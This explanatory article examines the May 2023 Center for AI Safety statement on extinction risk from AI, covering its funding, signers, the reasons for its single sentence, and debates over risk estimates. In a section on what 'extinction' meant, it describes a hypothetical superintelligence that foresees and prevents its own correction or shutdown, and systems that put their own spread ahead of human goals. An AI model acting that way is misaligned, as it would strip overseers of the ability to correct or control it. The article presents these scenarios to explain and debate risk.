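# The May 2023 one-sentence statement on AI extinction risk

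## The statement, its publisher and the spring of 2023

The Statement on AI Risk is a one-sentence declaration about the risk of human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI). The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published it on its website on 30 May 2023. It reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

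Hundreds of people signed the statement, including the chief executives of three frontier labs (companies that train the most capable AI models), OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks, also signed. David Krueger, an academic then at the University of Cambridge, had the idea of limiting the text to one sentence.

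CAIS wrote in a short preamble above the sentence that experts, journalists, policymakers and the public were already discussing many urgent risks from AI, yet people could still find it difficult to speak about the most severe ones. CAIS hoped the sentence would overcome this difficulty and "open up discussion". It also hoped to create common knowledge of how many experts took such risks seriously, meaning that everyone would know this and know that the others knew it too. The preamble was there from the first day, since *Sam Altman and other technologists warn that A.I. poses a 'risk of extinction'* (Bove, 2023) quoted from it in Fortune that morning.

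### The Center for AI Safety

CAIS was about a year old at the time. Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded it in 2022, and the profile *Center for AI Safety* on Cause IQ, a site that compiles the tax filings of American non-profits, dates its formation to April of that year. Hendrycks, the director, came to CAIS after a doctorate in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), CAIS described its mission as "reducing societal-scale risk from AI through research, field-building, and advocacy". Field-building here means bringing more people into AI safety research and giving them the means to do it. CAIS carried the adjective "societal-scale", which few people outside the field would have used in 2023, over from its mission into the statement.

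Before May 2023, CAIS's work was mostly academic. In 2022 it ran a workshop on machine-learning safety at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, which drew more than 140 papers. It also helped run a competition in detecting "trojans", hidden behaviours planted in a model that a particular input triggers; 70 teams sent in over 1,200 entries. A seven-month fellowship brought in a dozen academic philosophers to work on AI safety. In February 2023, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023), a newsletter reviewing the year, CAIS opened a free computing cluster for safety researchers, because many university groups could not afford experiments on large models. By November about 200 people were using it.

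Cause IQ lists five employees for CAIS in 2022, with spending of $816,760 and income of $6,660,060. When TIME profiled Hendrycks later in 2023, CAIS had "more than a dozen employees", so its staff probably numbered between those two figures when it published the statement.

The largest funder on record was Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that counts risks from advanced AI among its focus areas. Its *Center for AI Safety* (2022) records a recommendation of $5,160,000 for general support in November 2022. A second general grant, of $4,025,729, followed in April 2023, a month before the statement. Good Ventures, the foundation that paid it, gives the date in its *Center for AI Safety* (2023). (Cause IQ lists both sums under Good Ventures, so adding up the two funders' lists would count the same money twice.) Open Philanthropy put a further $1,433,000 towards the philosophy fellowship,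 a workshop and prizes for competitions at NeurIPS in 2022. The three grants come to about $10.6 million. Founders Pledge, another philanthropic organisation, gave $909,000.

The descriptions of the two general grants differ slightly. The November 2022 entry lists CAIS's work as technical research and field-building, while the April 2023 entry lists it as research, field-building and advocacy. A line in a grants database is thin evidence for a change of direction, but the timing fits. CAIS published the fifth issue of a newsletter for general readers on 9 May and the statement three weeks later.

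FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022, told a Delaware court in October 2023 that it had transferred at least $6.5 million to CAIS in 2022. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023) covered the motion, in which FTX sought a subpoena for details of the payments as part of a wider search for assets that had left the company. CAIS's accounts show contributions of $6,658,500 for all of 2022, which is too little to include both the FTX money and Open Philanthropy's November grant. Some of the money must have been recorded in another year or under another heading, or gone to another body, but the public figures do not show which.

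In October 2023 Open Philanthropy (2023) gave CAIS what it called an "exit grant" of $1,866,559, enough for about a year of operations and more than twice what CAIS had spent in 2022. Hendrycks also became safety adviser to xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk launched in July 2023, while continuing to run CAIS. He told TIME that he held no equity in xAI and took a salary of $1 a year to avoid a conflict of interest.

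### What "extinction" meant

Extinction risk is the chance that all humans die. It is narrower than existential risk, which also covers the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, for instance under a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Those who spoke of extinction from AI in 2023 mostly had two routes in mind. The first is loss of control. Engineers train modern AI systems on data and examples instead of writing out their behaviour, so they cannot be sure what aims a system has picked up. With a chatbot, the result may be a wrong or offensive answer. With a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, the worry is that a system with the wrong aims would foresee attempts to correct it or switch it off, and prevent them. Cheddar, a news outlet, described this as a fear of systems "outsmarting humans and running wild". Hendrycks's version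 starts from competition. If developers race each other, the systems that spread will be those best at getting themselves used and copied, and these may come to put their own spread ahead of human goals.

The second route is through people's use of AI. A state or a terrorist group could use AI to design a pathogen, or armies could hand over so much of their fighting to machines that a war escalated until no one could stop it. Hendrycks told TIME that an international arms race in AI would have an 80% chance of ending in a catastrophe that could kill "all or most of humanity". This is a personal estimate with no published calculation behind it, and killing most of humanity would not strictly be extinction.

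Accounts of how either would happen were often vague. Roose (2023) wrote in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, his New York Times report on the day of the launch, that researchers "sometimes stop short of explaining" it. Some press coverage also confused the issue by bringing in sentience. The Spokesman-Review's *AI poses 'risk of extinction' on par with nukes, tech leaders say* (2023), a reprint of a Washington Post story, described a scenario in which the technology "grows sentient" and tries to destroy humans. The argument about control does not depend on sentience, because a system that felt nothing would be just as dangerous if it were capable enough and had the wrong aim.

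### From ChatGPT to the launch

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that could write text and computer code on request, in November 2022. Millions of people tried it, and Microsoft and Google released their own chatbots early in 2023. In March OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model. Until then the idea that AI might endanger humanity had circulated mainly among a group of researchers, philosophers and donors. Now many more people had used a system that seemed to understand what they typed, and could see three rich companies hurrying to build better ones.

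Later in March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, referred to here as the pause letter. Its signers asked for a six-month halt to the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 and described "an out-of-control race to develop and deploy ever more powerful digital minds". More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed, including Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but few people from the leading labs did. Hinton did not sign either, and told CNN that a halt was unrealistic because "if people in America stop, people in China wouldn't". No halt followed, as Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype* noted at the end of May.

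At the start of May, Hinton left Google so that he could speak more freely about the dangers of AI. He was 75, and his research had done as much as anyone's to make systems like ChatGPT possible, so his resignation was front-page news and his warnings were hard to dismiss as an outsider's. That month he told the Washington Post that superintelligent AI might be only 20 years away, adding, "This is not science fiction."

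On 4 May the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, were among the company heads who met President Joe Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris at the White House to discuss AI. On 16 May Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee; a photograph in the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) shows him waiting to speak. "I think if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," he told the senators, and he asked them to regulate it. He also backed a rule that would make the developers of the largest models register for a government licence. He defended OpenAI's decision to build something so risky by arguing that it was better to let many people use the technology early, while society could still learn to judge its risks, than to wait until it was too powerful to control.

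The week before the statement came out, Altman and two other OpenAI executives went further than the statement in a blog post. They proposed that the leading developers cooperate, that researchers do more technical work on large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT), and that governments set up an international body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The new body would inspect AI systems, test whether they met safety standards and restrict their use.

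So by the last days of May there were several concrete proposals in circulation, and some of the people about to sign the statement had made them. None of them is in it. The text that CAIS published on 30 May has 22 words; Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, told his readers that he was giving them the whole thing and not a sample quote. Roose and the Washington Post both counted more than 350 signers that day, and the total had passed 500 by the time TIME wrote about it. CAIS also posted the statement on the EA Forum, the discussion board of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and many of whom put AI near the top of the list of dangers. The title of that Center for AI Safety post announced that "AGI Labs" had signed, and put them ahead of the academics. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the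 usual name for an AI that can match humans across a wide range of tasks.)

Bove noticed at once that the signers had set no specific goal beyond discussion. They did not ask for a pause, licences or an international agency. Hendrycks went a little further in the press release, saying it was not too early to "put guardrails in place and set up institutions", though he did not specify which ones. He also said that the dangers of future AI needed the same level of effort as the world had put into reducing the risk of nuclear war.

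## Why the statement was kept to one sentence

Krueger had been trying to get AI researchers to talk about extinction for about ten years before he started the statement. In 2012 he learned about deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, from Hinton's online lectures, and he went to Montreal to study under Bengio. Until then he had thought AI was centuries away, he said in a 2026 interview with Mattila, *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* He had heard people outside the field argue that a superintelligence might kill everyone, and he assumed the experts would have an answer. He found that hardly anyone in the field had thought about it.

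In *Facing AI extinction*, a New Scientist column published in April 2023, the month before the statement, Krueger said the main reasons researchers had not taken the risk seriously were "cultural and historical". AI had been through several rounds of hype and disappointment, and by 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they matched human intelligence. They worked on narrower problems such as self-driving cars. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers dismissed them as ignorant and their worries as science fiction. Another reason was that no safe experiment can settle whether an AI system would kill everyone. Krueger opened the column with a White House press conference at which the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, could not suppress her laughter at a question about everyone on Earth dying because of AI.

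In 2026 Krueger told a committee of the Canadian House of Commons that he had "initiated" the statement, but he did not explain there why he wanted a single sentence or mention any earlier drafts. The reasons on record come from Hendrycks, who gave them to several reporters on the day of the launch.

### What a longer text would have cost

CAIS kept the statement short partly with its signers in mind. Hendrycks told the Associated Press that the short text was meant to include scientists who might disagree about which risks were most likely or how to prevent them. He told Fortune that with a longer text, "people might object to small details".

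Each claim added to a letter can reduce the number of people willing to sign it, even if every claim is popular. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 1,000 researchers are willing to consider signing a letter that makes five claims, and 800 of them accept each claim. If their views on the claims are independent and they sign only if they accept all five, the letter gets 1,000 × 0.8⁵ signatures, or about 328. Hendrycks told Roose that CAIS had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions". If 95% of the same researchers accepted each of 30 proposals, again independently, only about 215 would accept them all.

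Real opinions are not independent. Someone who believes that AI could escape human control is also more likely to favour an international agency to prevent it. If the same 800 people accepted every claim, a text with five claims would get as many signatures as a text with one. People also sign letters that they only mostly agree with. And the calculation leaves out anyone who would refuse to sign a text because it said too little, such as a researcher who would sign only if it also mentioned present harms. A figure of a third is therefore too pessimistic for most real letters, but an extra claim still usually loses more people than it brings in.

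Demands are harder to agree on than claims, because some people can reject a demand for asking too much and others for asking too little. For example, Altman complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", and Hinton thought a halt was unrealistic. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, thought the letter asked for far too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that six months would not close the gap between what AI systems could do and what anyone knew about making them safe. AI had taken more than 60 years to get to where it was, he wrote, and solving the safety of superhuman AI could reasonably take at least half as long.

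Altman, Hinton and Yudkowsky all signed the statement. Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI* quotes a message in which Yudkowsky explained his decision to the magazine. He wrote that the sentence "sounds true" both to people who think the problem is more or less under control and to people who think AGI will kill everyone by default unless there is a vast effort to stop it. "That's a tent large enough to include me," he wrote. It is hard to think of a specific policy that he and Altman would both have signed in May 2023.

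The leaders of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had rejected the pause letter's call for a voluntary halt. Two months later, according to Cheddar, Microsoft's chief technology and science officers signed the statement, as did Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and two executives in charge of Google's AI policy. Robert Wright's NonZero Newsletter said the statement had a much higher "AI eminence quotient" than the earlier letter, and a lower "clown quotient", since Musk had not signed it.

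The lack of a demand does not fully explain why Altman and Hinton signed the statement but not the pause letter. The statement came two eventful months after the letter, and a different organisation approached the signers. Hinton had left Google in between, and Meyer noted that he had avoided criticising any company while he worked there. Still, both men's stated objections to the letter were about the pause, and the statement did not call for one.

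Hendrycks also kept the statement short for readers' sake, telling Roose that a long list of proposals "dilutes the message". He said much the same to Fortune about longer statements in general. Newspapers could print all 22 words, so editors did not have to choose which part to report. In *AI 14*, an issue of his weekly round-up of AI news, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) wrote that CNN and the New York Times had put the focus "squarely on exactly the right thing", by which he meant extinction. One commenter on the EA Forum copy of the launch post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expected such a simple text to help the discussion "stay on topic".

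Judging by the same comment thread, adding even one more example might have lost the statement support. One reader asked why the sentence compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war but not with climate change. Others thought the omission was wise. One of them wrote that in the United States, the left would have attacked the comparison as a sign that the signers did not care enough about the climate, and the right would have taken it as evidence that AI risk was just as fake and political. Another thought that many people would refuse to treat extinction from AI as comparable to climate change at all. These are guesses by supporters, and CAIS may have had other reasons.

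The word "extinction" must have put off some potential signatories, since a sentence about "serious harm" from AI would have been easier to sign. Krueger told the Associated Press that he was "not wedded to some particular kind of risk" and saw many ways for things to go badly, but that extinction caused by systems out of human control was historically the most controversial. He and Hendrycks wanted researchers to be able to raise that subject in public, so the statement had to mention it.

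### From private worry to common knowledge

The Center for AI Safety also wanted the list of names to create what the statement's preamble called "common knowledge." Many people can hold a view without knowing that others share it, and this affects what they are willing to say.

Suppose eight of the 20 researchers in a department privately think that AI could cause human extinction. Each would say so in a seminar if she believed that at least five colleagues agreed, because then she would not look like a crank. But nobody has brought the subject up, so each guesses that one or two others might agree, and keeps quiet. The other seven base their own guesses partly on her silence. All eight would speak up if they knew about each other, but the department can go on like this for years.

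Privately telling a worried researcher how many colleagues share her concern would only partly solve this, because they would not know the number and she might still expect them to think her odd if she spoke up. An anonymous survey has a similar weakness if few people read it. A public list that everyone hears about on the same morning works better, since each reader can assume that the others have seen it too. A doctoral student whose supervisor finds the subject silly can also point to Hinton's name on the list, which an anonymous survey would not give her. CAIS published more than 350 names at once, so nobody had to be the first.

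Hendrycks told Roose that there was "a very common misconception, even in the A.I. community" that only "a handful of doomers" were concerned about the risk, when many people expressed concern in private. He called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders. He told the Associated Press that worried researchers had been "silently speaking among each other". The organisers also announced the statement on LessWrong, an online forum where people had discussed the dangers of superintelligence for years. In that post, *Statement on AI Extinction* (2023), they said they hoped to move extinction from AI further into the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people can raise in public without seeming absurd.

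Supporters thought the statement had worked immediately. ABC News' *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* quoted Connor Leahy, head of the London AI company Conjecture, who took the statement as proof that the reality of the threat was now "common knowledge" and widely accepted. A list of several hundred names can make it common knowledge that those people, some of them very eminent, think the threat is real, but it cannot show that the field as a whole accepts this. Some of the field's best-known members had not signed, including Yann LeCun of Meta, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio.

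The statement's brevity also made it easier for signers to understand it differently from other readers, in which case the list would misrepresent what they believed. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, signed it and was then surprised by the headlines. Two days later, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Schneier (2023) explained that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had noticed the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, agreed that AI belonged in the same category, and paid too little attention to the word "extinction". He concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements. He probably would not have signed a longer text that spelled out a scenario, and the list would have been slightly more accurate without him. One public retraction among hundreds of signers does not suggest that such misreadings were common, though others may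 have had the same second thoughts without publishing them.

### How good the evidence for a taboo is

All of this assumes that researchers were keeping quiet about something they believed. Krueger made the strongest claim that they were. He told the Canadian committee that extinction had been a taboo subject for most of his time in the field, that researchers "feared for their careers if they talked about it", and that this had set back the public conversation by years. In 2023 he told the Associated Press that people used to mock him for his concerns. He added that some colleagues hesitated to speak because they did not want to seem to be claiming that AI was conscious or "doing something magic".

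Krueger and Hendrycks had an interest in claiming that researchers were keeping quiet about extinction risk, since the case for the statement depended on it. Krueger's opening remarks to the committee contain no example of a researcher whose career had suffered. The New Scientist column shows that he was complaining about his field's attitude before the statement existed, but much of what he described there is disagreement and ignorance of the arguments. A researcher who says nothing about extinction because she thinks the idea is silly is not observing a taboo, but outsiders cannot tell her apart from one who is afraid to speak.

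There were other reasons for silence. Hinton's had to do with his employer. Altman, one of the industry leaders supposedly going public with their concerns, had already told a Senate subcommittee in public two weeks earlier that the technology could "go quite wrong", though that is vaguer than extinction. A commenter on the EA Forum was glad to see signers who had not been very vocal before, and named the philosopher David Chalmers, the climate writer Bill McKibben and Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister. None of them was an AI researcher with a career in the field to protect, and McKibben had warned about AI in a book two decades earlier.

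The best evidence that worried AI researchers had been holding back is that hundreds signed when CAIS gave them the chance. The list of names made the front pages, but it would have surprised nobody if everyone who was worried had already felt free to speak. Researchers more likely held back because they underestimated how many others were worried than because they feared for their careers, since that fear would also have kept junior researchers off a public list.

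The taboo seems to have weakened after the statement, though it is harder to say why. In the same week, a reporter again raised the subject at the White House, and Mowshowitz noted that this time "no one laughed". The people in that room were journalists and officials, so their reaction is weak evidence about computer science departments. The following week Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher who did not believe in the danger, devoted his newsletter to it. Ng (2023), in *Existential Risk?*, admitted that the signers included scientists he really respected, and the heading called for "a real conversation about the realistic risks". The preamble had hoped only to open up discussion, and Ng joined it without changing his mind. One signer later wrote on LessWrong that he showed the sentence and some of the names on a slide in almost every talk he gave to charities, business leaders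 and officials. He thought ChatGPT had made it respectable to say that AI could be very capable, and that the statement had made it respectable to say that AI could cause extinction.

By September 2026, researchers at the frontier labs were discussing extinction risk in blunt terms that would have been startling three years earlier. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic that month and warned that AI could kill everyone, his former colleagues supported him under their own names. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, put the odds of extinction within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reported that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were generally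 more worried. It also reported support for Coxon among researchers at OpenAI.

These people work on safety, and several of them are at the lab where such views were always most accepted. AI systems had also become far more capable since 2023, which would have made people more willing to speak even without the statement. Fortune counted at least five notable resignations over safety or mass statements from frontier labs since 2023. The statement came early in that series and probably made the later ones easier, but its effect can't be separated from that of the technology using the available record.

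### A text that nobody can break

The drawback of the short text was that it committed the signers to nothing. *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, by the German broadcaster DW, listed what the statement left out: what the risks were, how severe the signers thought them, how to reduce them and who should be responsible. Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI at the University of Bath, called the statement well-intentioned but vague in comments to the Science Media Centre, a British organisation that collects experts' reactions for journalists. He objected that it described no scenario in which eight billion people would die.

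The pause letter called for a six-month stop, so anyone could check afterwards whether the labs had complied, and they had not. The statement allows no such check. A chief executive could have signed it and started a larger training run the same day without contradicting it. Meyer thought this was "no doubt a big draw" for people like Altman and Amodei, whose future options the text did not limit. Someone who sincerely wanted strict rules could have signed just as easily, so a signature alone doesn't show whether the signer wanted them.

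The pause letter made a clear demand but also achieved little, and few of the people who could have met the demand signed it. CAIS left out any demand and got those people to sign. Hendrycks seems to have wanted agreement on the problem first and remedies afterwards. He told Fortune he hoped the statement would inspire "additional thought on policies that could actually reduce these risks". That plan is reasonable if the remedies follow, but the statement set no duty or deadline for producing them.

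Krueger was disappointed. He told Mattila that he had been hoping for "more of a reaction from governments" after 2023. He joined the founding team of the British government's AI Safety Institute but soon left, partly because the job kept him from speaking to the public and partly because he thought its work inadequate to the risk. He then started an organisation called Evitable to campaign against the race to build superintelligence. In his launch post, *AI is not inevitable*, he proposed that governments get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. He was not sure that this was the best plan, and he acknowledged that many people he talked to found it radical or unrealistic. Their reaction roughly fits the expectation that more specific proposals attract fewer supporters.

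He still wants a broad coalition, but he now seeks agreement on policy rather than on the risk. In 2023 he and CAIS asked people to agree that the risk of extinction deserved attention, whatever they thought should be done about it. The launch post for Evitable says readers need not believe in the extinction risk, or even that superintelligence is a real thing, as long as they agree that countries should not fully back the companies trying to build it.

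## What the sentence says and what it leaves open

Altman and Yudkowsky could both sign the 22-word sentence because most of its words allow more than one reading. A signer accepts that AI could kill everyone and that the world should work to make this less likely. Signers still disagreed about how likely extinction is, when it might happen, what kind of system would cause it and who should prevent it.

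### "Mitigating the risk of extinction"

Mitigating a harm usually means making it less severe. Extinction can't be made less severe, so here "mitigating" can only mean making it less likely or delaying it. The word also sets no target, so it covers both a lab testing its models a little more carefully before release and a government outlawing the training of new ones. If CAIS had written "eliminating", a chief executive who planned to keep building more powerful systems would have found the sentence harder to sign.

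The words "the risk" presuppose that a risk exists, much as "fixing the leak should be a priority" presupposes a leak. Somebody who puts the chance at zero therefore can't sensibly sign, a point Schneier overlooked. The statement doesn't specify how large the risk is. One early reader complained that it doesn't even call the probability non-trivial, which is literally true. But nobody would call for a worldwide effort against something with a one-in-a-trillion chance, so signers do imply that the odds are high enough to worry about.

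"Extinction" is the most exact word in the sentence. People in the field often give their odds of disaster as "p(doom)", but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explained in September 2026 that some of them mean the death of all humans while others mean the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The statement avoids that ambiguity, but it is narrower than what several signers were arguing for. In a May 2023 blog post, Bengio defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could be "catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans", perhaps endangering societies or the species. An AI that killed a third of humanity would meet that definition but fall outside the statement.

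CAIS gave no date either, so people could sign whether they expected the danger within five years or in the next century. The day after the launch, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the computer scientists Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan published a reply, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They thought that most signers believed runaway AI was still far off and would take a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. They concluded that people should give more weight to closer harms, and Schneier quoted this with approval when he explained his own second thoughts. Their view of the signers was a guess about what hundreds of people believed, and it was wrong about Hinton, at least, who had already abandoned his earlier estimate that superintelligence was 30 to 50 years away or more.

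### "From AI"

In its press release, the Center for AI Safety described the danger as coming from "advanced, future AI systems", but the sentence refers simply to "AI". A newspaper reader whose only experience of AI was ChatGPT could easily have concluded that the signers were afraid of ChatGPT.

The phrase "extinction from AI" also covers both routes that people had in mind in 2023, an AI that escapes control and an AI that somebody uses as a weapon. If a cult killed everyone with a virus that AI had helped it design, that would be extinction from AI. The NonZero Newsletter pointed out that such a case would also be a pandemic, which the sentence lists as a separate risk. The overlap does no harm in a declaration like this, but it would matter to anyone trying to divide a budget between the two risks.

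The statement doesn't specify how large a part AI must play for an extinction to count as "extinction from AI". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who later signed it, discussed a similar ambiguity in March 2023, while he was working on safety at OpenAI. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* he wrote that his estimate of the danger depended on how the question was phrased. He put the chance of some existential catastrophe in the coming century well above 2%, because of nuclear war, runaway climate change or the collapse of ecosystems, and he expected AI to play some part in any such catastrophe because it would play a part in everything. But he put the chance that the race to build generative AI would have "a central causal role in the extinction of humanity" at about 2%. "Extinction from AI" fits this narrower question best, but a signer could reasonably have had the broader one in mind.

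### "A global priority alongside"

CAIS wrote "a" global priority, so AI need not come first. Lazar and colleagues still took the phrase to be demanding, because they understood global priorities as the problems that are both most important and most urgent. In May 2023 the pandemic was still going on, Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and catastrophic climate change had very likely begun. They doubted that extinction from AI was equally pressing. Their reading is fair, but a distant danger can be urgent if preventing it takes a long time, and Yudkowsky had argued two months earlier that making superhuman AI safe could take 30 years.

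CAIS could have chosen a much stronger adjective, such as "overriding". One contributor to a later collection of expert opinions, the Imagining Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, used that word in a sentence that otherwise nearly matched the statement. The contributor thought extinction could be more likely than not, and argued that no other effort at resilience matters if humanity dies out. A government that accepted "overriding" would have to stop AI development if safety required it, but one that accepted "a global priority" could still rank something else higher that year.

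"Alongside" groups the risks as priorities without implying that they are equally likely or equally deadly. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a nuclear war has a 10% chance of happening this century and would kill a billion people, while extinction from AI has a 1.25% chance and would kill eight billion. Multiplying the chance by the deaths gives 100 million in both cases. One could reasonably give the two similar priority, even though the war is eight times as likely and the extinction eight times as deadly.

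CAIS itself blurred this distinction. It headed the press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which sounds like a comparison of size, and one newspaper headline that day described AI as "on par with nukes". Someone who read only the headlines would have thought the signers had measured the two dangers and found them equal.

How much effort a signer was calling for depends on how well one thinks the world deals with pandemics and nuclear weapons. Hendrycks thought the world had "successfully cooperated" on nuclear war and wanted the same for AI, which would take a great deal of effort. Schneier had thought AI deserved as much effort as future pandemics get, which he called "a really low bar". A commenter on CAIS's launch post on the EA Forum had a similar worry, that the world seemed to be neglecting both risks.

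The word "global" doesn't specify who should act. In the press release, Hendrycks called on "the AI industry and governments around the world", but the sentence assigns no duty to either, for the same reason that it contains no remedies.

### Two per cent and fifty per cent

Signers can disagree widely about the odds of extinction from AI. Suppose one puts them at 2% and another at 50%. With about eight billion people alive, the first estimate implies an expected 160 million deaths (0.02 × 8 billion), about twice as many as died in the Second World War. The second implies four billion. Either number is large enough to make the problem a global priority, so both people can sign the statement as written.

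A one-in-a-million chance of extinction from AI amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, about as many as occur on the world's roads in two or three days. On these grounds alone, it would be odd for someone who held that estimate to rank the risk with nuclear war. The sentence therefore separates people who think the risk is more than negligible from people who do not, but it does not show how the people in the first group differ.

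The urgency also depends on the period the risk covers. If the 2% covers the rest of the century, it works out to roughly two million expected deaths a year. If it covers the next ten years, it works out to 16 million a year, and a reasonable person might drop other things to deal with it.

The two signers would disagree about a law that cut the risk by a tenth but slowed down AI in medicine, leading to 100 million more deaths over several decades. (These numbers are invented too.) For the first signer, the law lowers the risk from 2% to 1.8% and saves 16 million expected lives, so it does more harm than good. For the second, it lowers the risk from 50% to 45% and saves 400 million, so it does much more good than harm. Real signers have disagreed in much the same way. Aaronson, at 2%, favoured continuing AI research "with extreme caution", while Yudkowsky had wanted far more than a six-month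 pause.

Not everybody accepts this way of counting. Some people think extinction is far worse than eight billion deaths because it also prevents every future life, and others would not give up much today to avoid a 2% chance of anything. Still, the multiplication explains how people with such different estimates of the odds signed the same statement.

### Whether the odds mean anything

All of this depends on the percentages, which some critics think are worthless. Narayanan returned to the subject in 2024 with Sayash Kapoor, one of his doctoral students at Princeton. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argued that governments should ignore such estimates.

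An insurer can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to past accidents among similar drivers. Extinction by AI has no similar cases, and the substitutes people have tried, such as the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution, are not evidence of whether anyone can build or control a superintelligence. Astronomers can calculate the danger from asteroids because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics of large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of technical progress and politics. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, and their judgements differ enormously. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and people with strong forecasting records spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was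 3%, but a quarter of them said 12% or more and a quarter said 0.25% or less. The median among the experienced forecasters was 0.38%. In expected deaths, 3% is 240 million and 0.38% is about 30 million.

Even a superb record of forecasting events such as elections wouldn't show that someone's estimate of extinction risk is accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a thought experiment. One forecaster always knows the true probability of an event. Another knows it too, but never gives a figure below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of ten thousand. The two forecasters differ only on rare events, and each such event changes their scores by a tiny amount. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

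They also suspected that the published figures are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. The stakes are so large that even a guess of 1% is enough to justify stopping AI development, but they argued that governments should not restrict people's freedom based on a number that reasonable people can reject. If one also counts everyone who might ever live, even a tiny probability outweighs everything else. They compared this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of an eternity in hell makes it rational to believe in God.

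The statement gives no probability of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor called it "admirably blunt" for that reason, though they strongly disagreed with its substance. Their objection applies to the private reasoning of a signer who multiplies a 2% chance of extinction by 8 billion people to get 160 million expected deaths.

The podcast Doom Debates replied that they had misunderstood Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses how strongly someone believes something and doesn't require past cases. This reply misses the point, because they had granted that people may put probabilities on unique events and were objecting that these particular probabilities are unreliable.

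Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, gave a better answer in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argued that people who refuse to give numbers make forecasts anyway, and that "negligible", a word Narayanan and Kapoor use, is a forecast nobody can check. In her example, one person puts the risk at one in a million and another at 10%, and then an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down the American power grid for a day. The second person had thought such an attack 80% likely and moves only to 10.2%. The first had given it a 1% chance and jumps to one in a thousand. The first person's numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of an event that would raise the risk to one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. Hickman calls the jump tenfold, and a tenfold rise, to one in 100,000, would have been consistent.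 Her mistake helps her case, because it shows up only when the forecasts are in numbers.

Hickman also pointed to forecasts of the war in Ukraine. Metaculus users put the chance of a Russian invasion at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before it happened, while several commentators were still saying it would not. But wars between neighbours are common and that question was settled within weeks, so the case is no evidence that anybody can forecast extinction. Her stronger comparison is with nuclear weapons. She quoted the analyst James Acton, who likened forecasting their use today to predicting a modern American election using only results from before 1804. Governments still plan for nuclear war. The statement compares AI risk to a risk that is hard to forecast for much the same reason, although nuclear weapons exist and their effects are known, while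 superintelligence is still hypothetical.

Narayanan and Kapoor had claimed that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk. In a comment on the essay in the AI Snake Oil newsletter, Aryeh Englander asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. He was happy to favour policies that do good whether the risk is negligible or high. In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor defend their position by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom.

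The objection seems right about cost-benefit calculations like the one above, where the answer depends entirely on a made-up percentage. It weakens the statement less, because a signer only has to think the risk isn't negligible, and poor estimates are no reason to think it is. Hinton appears to accept both that the risk isn't negligible and that the estimates are poor. According to Axios, he puts the chance at 10% to 20%, and he told CNN that anyone who offers such a figure is "really just making a wild guess".

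### Pandemics and nuclear war, but not climate change

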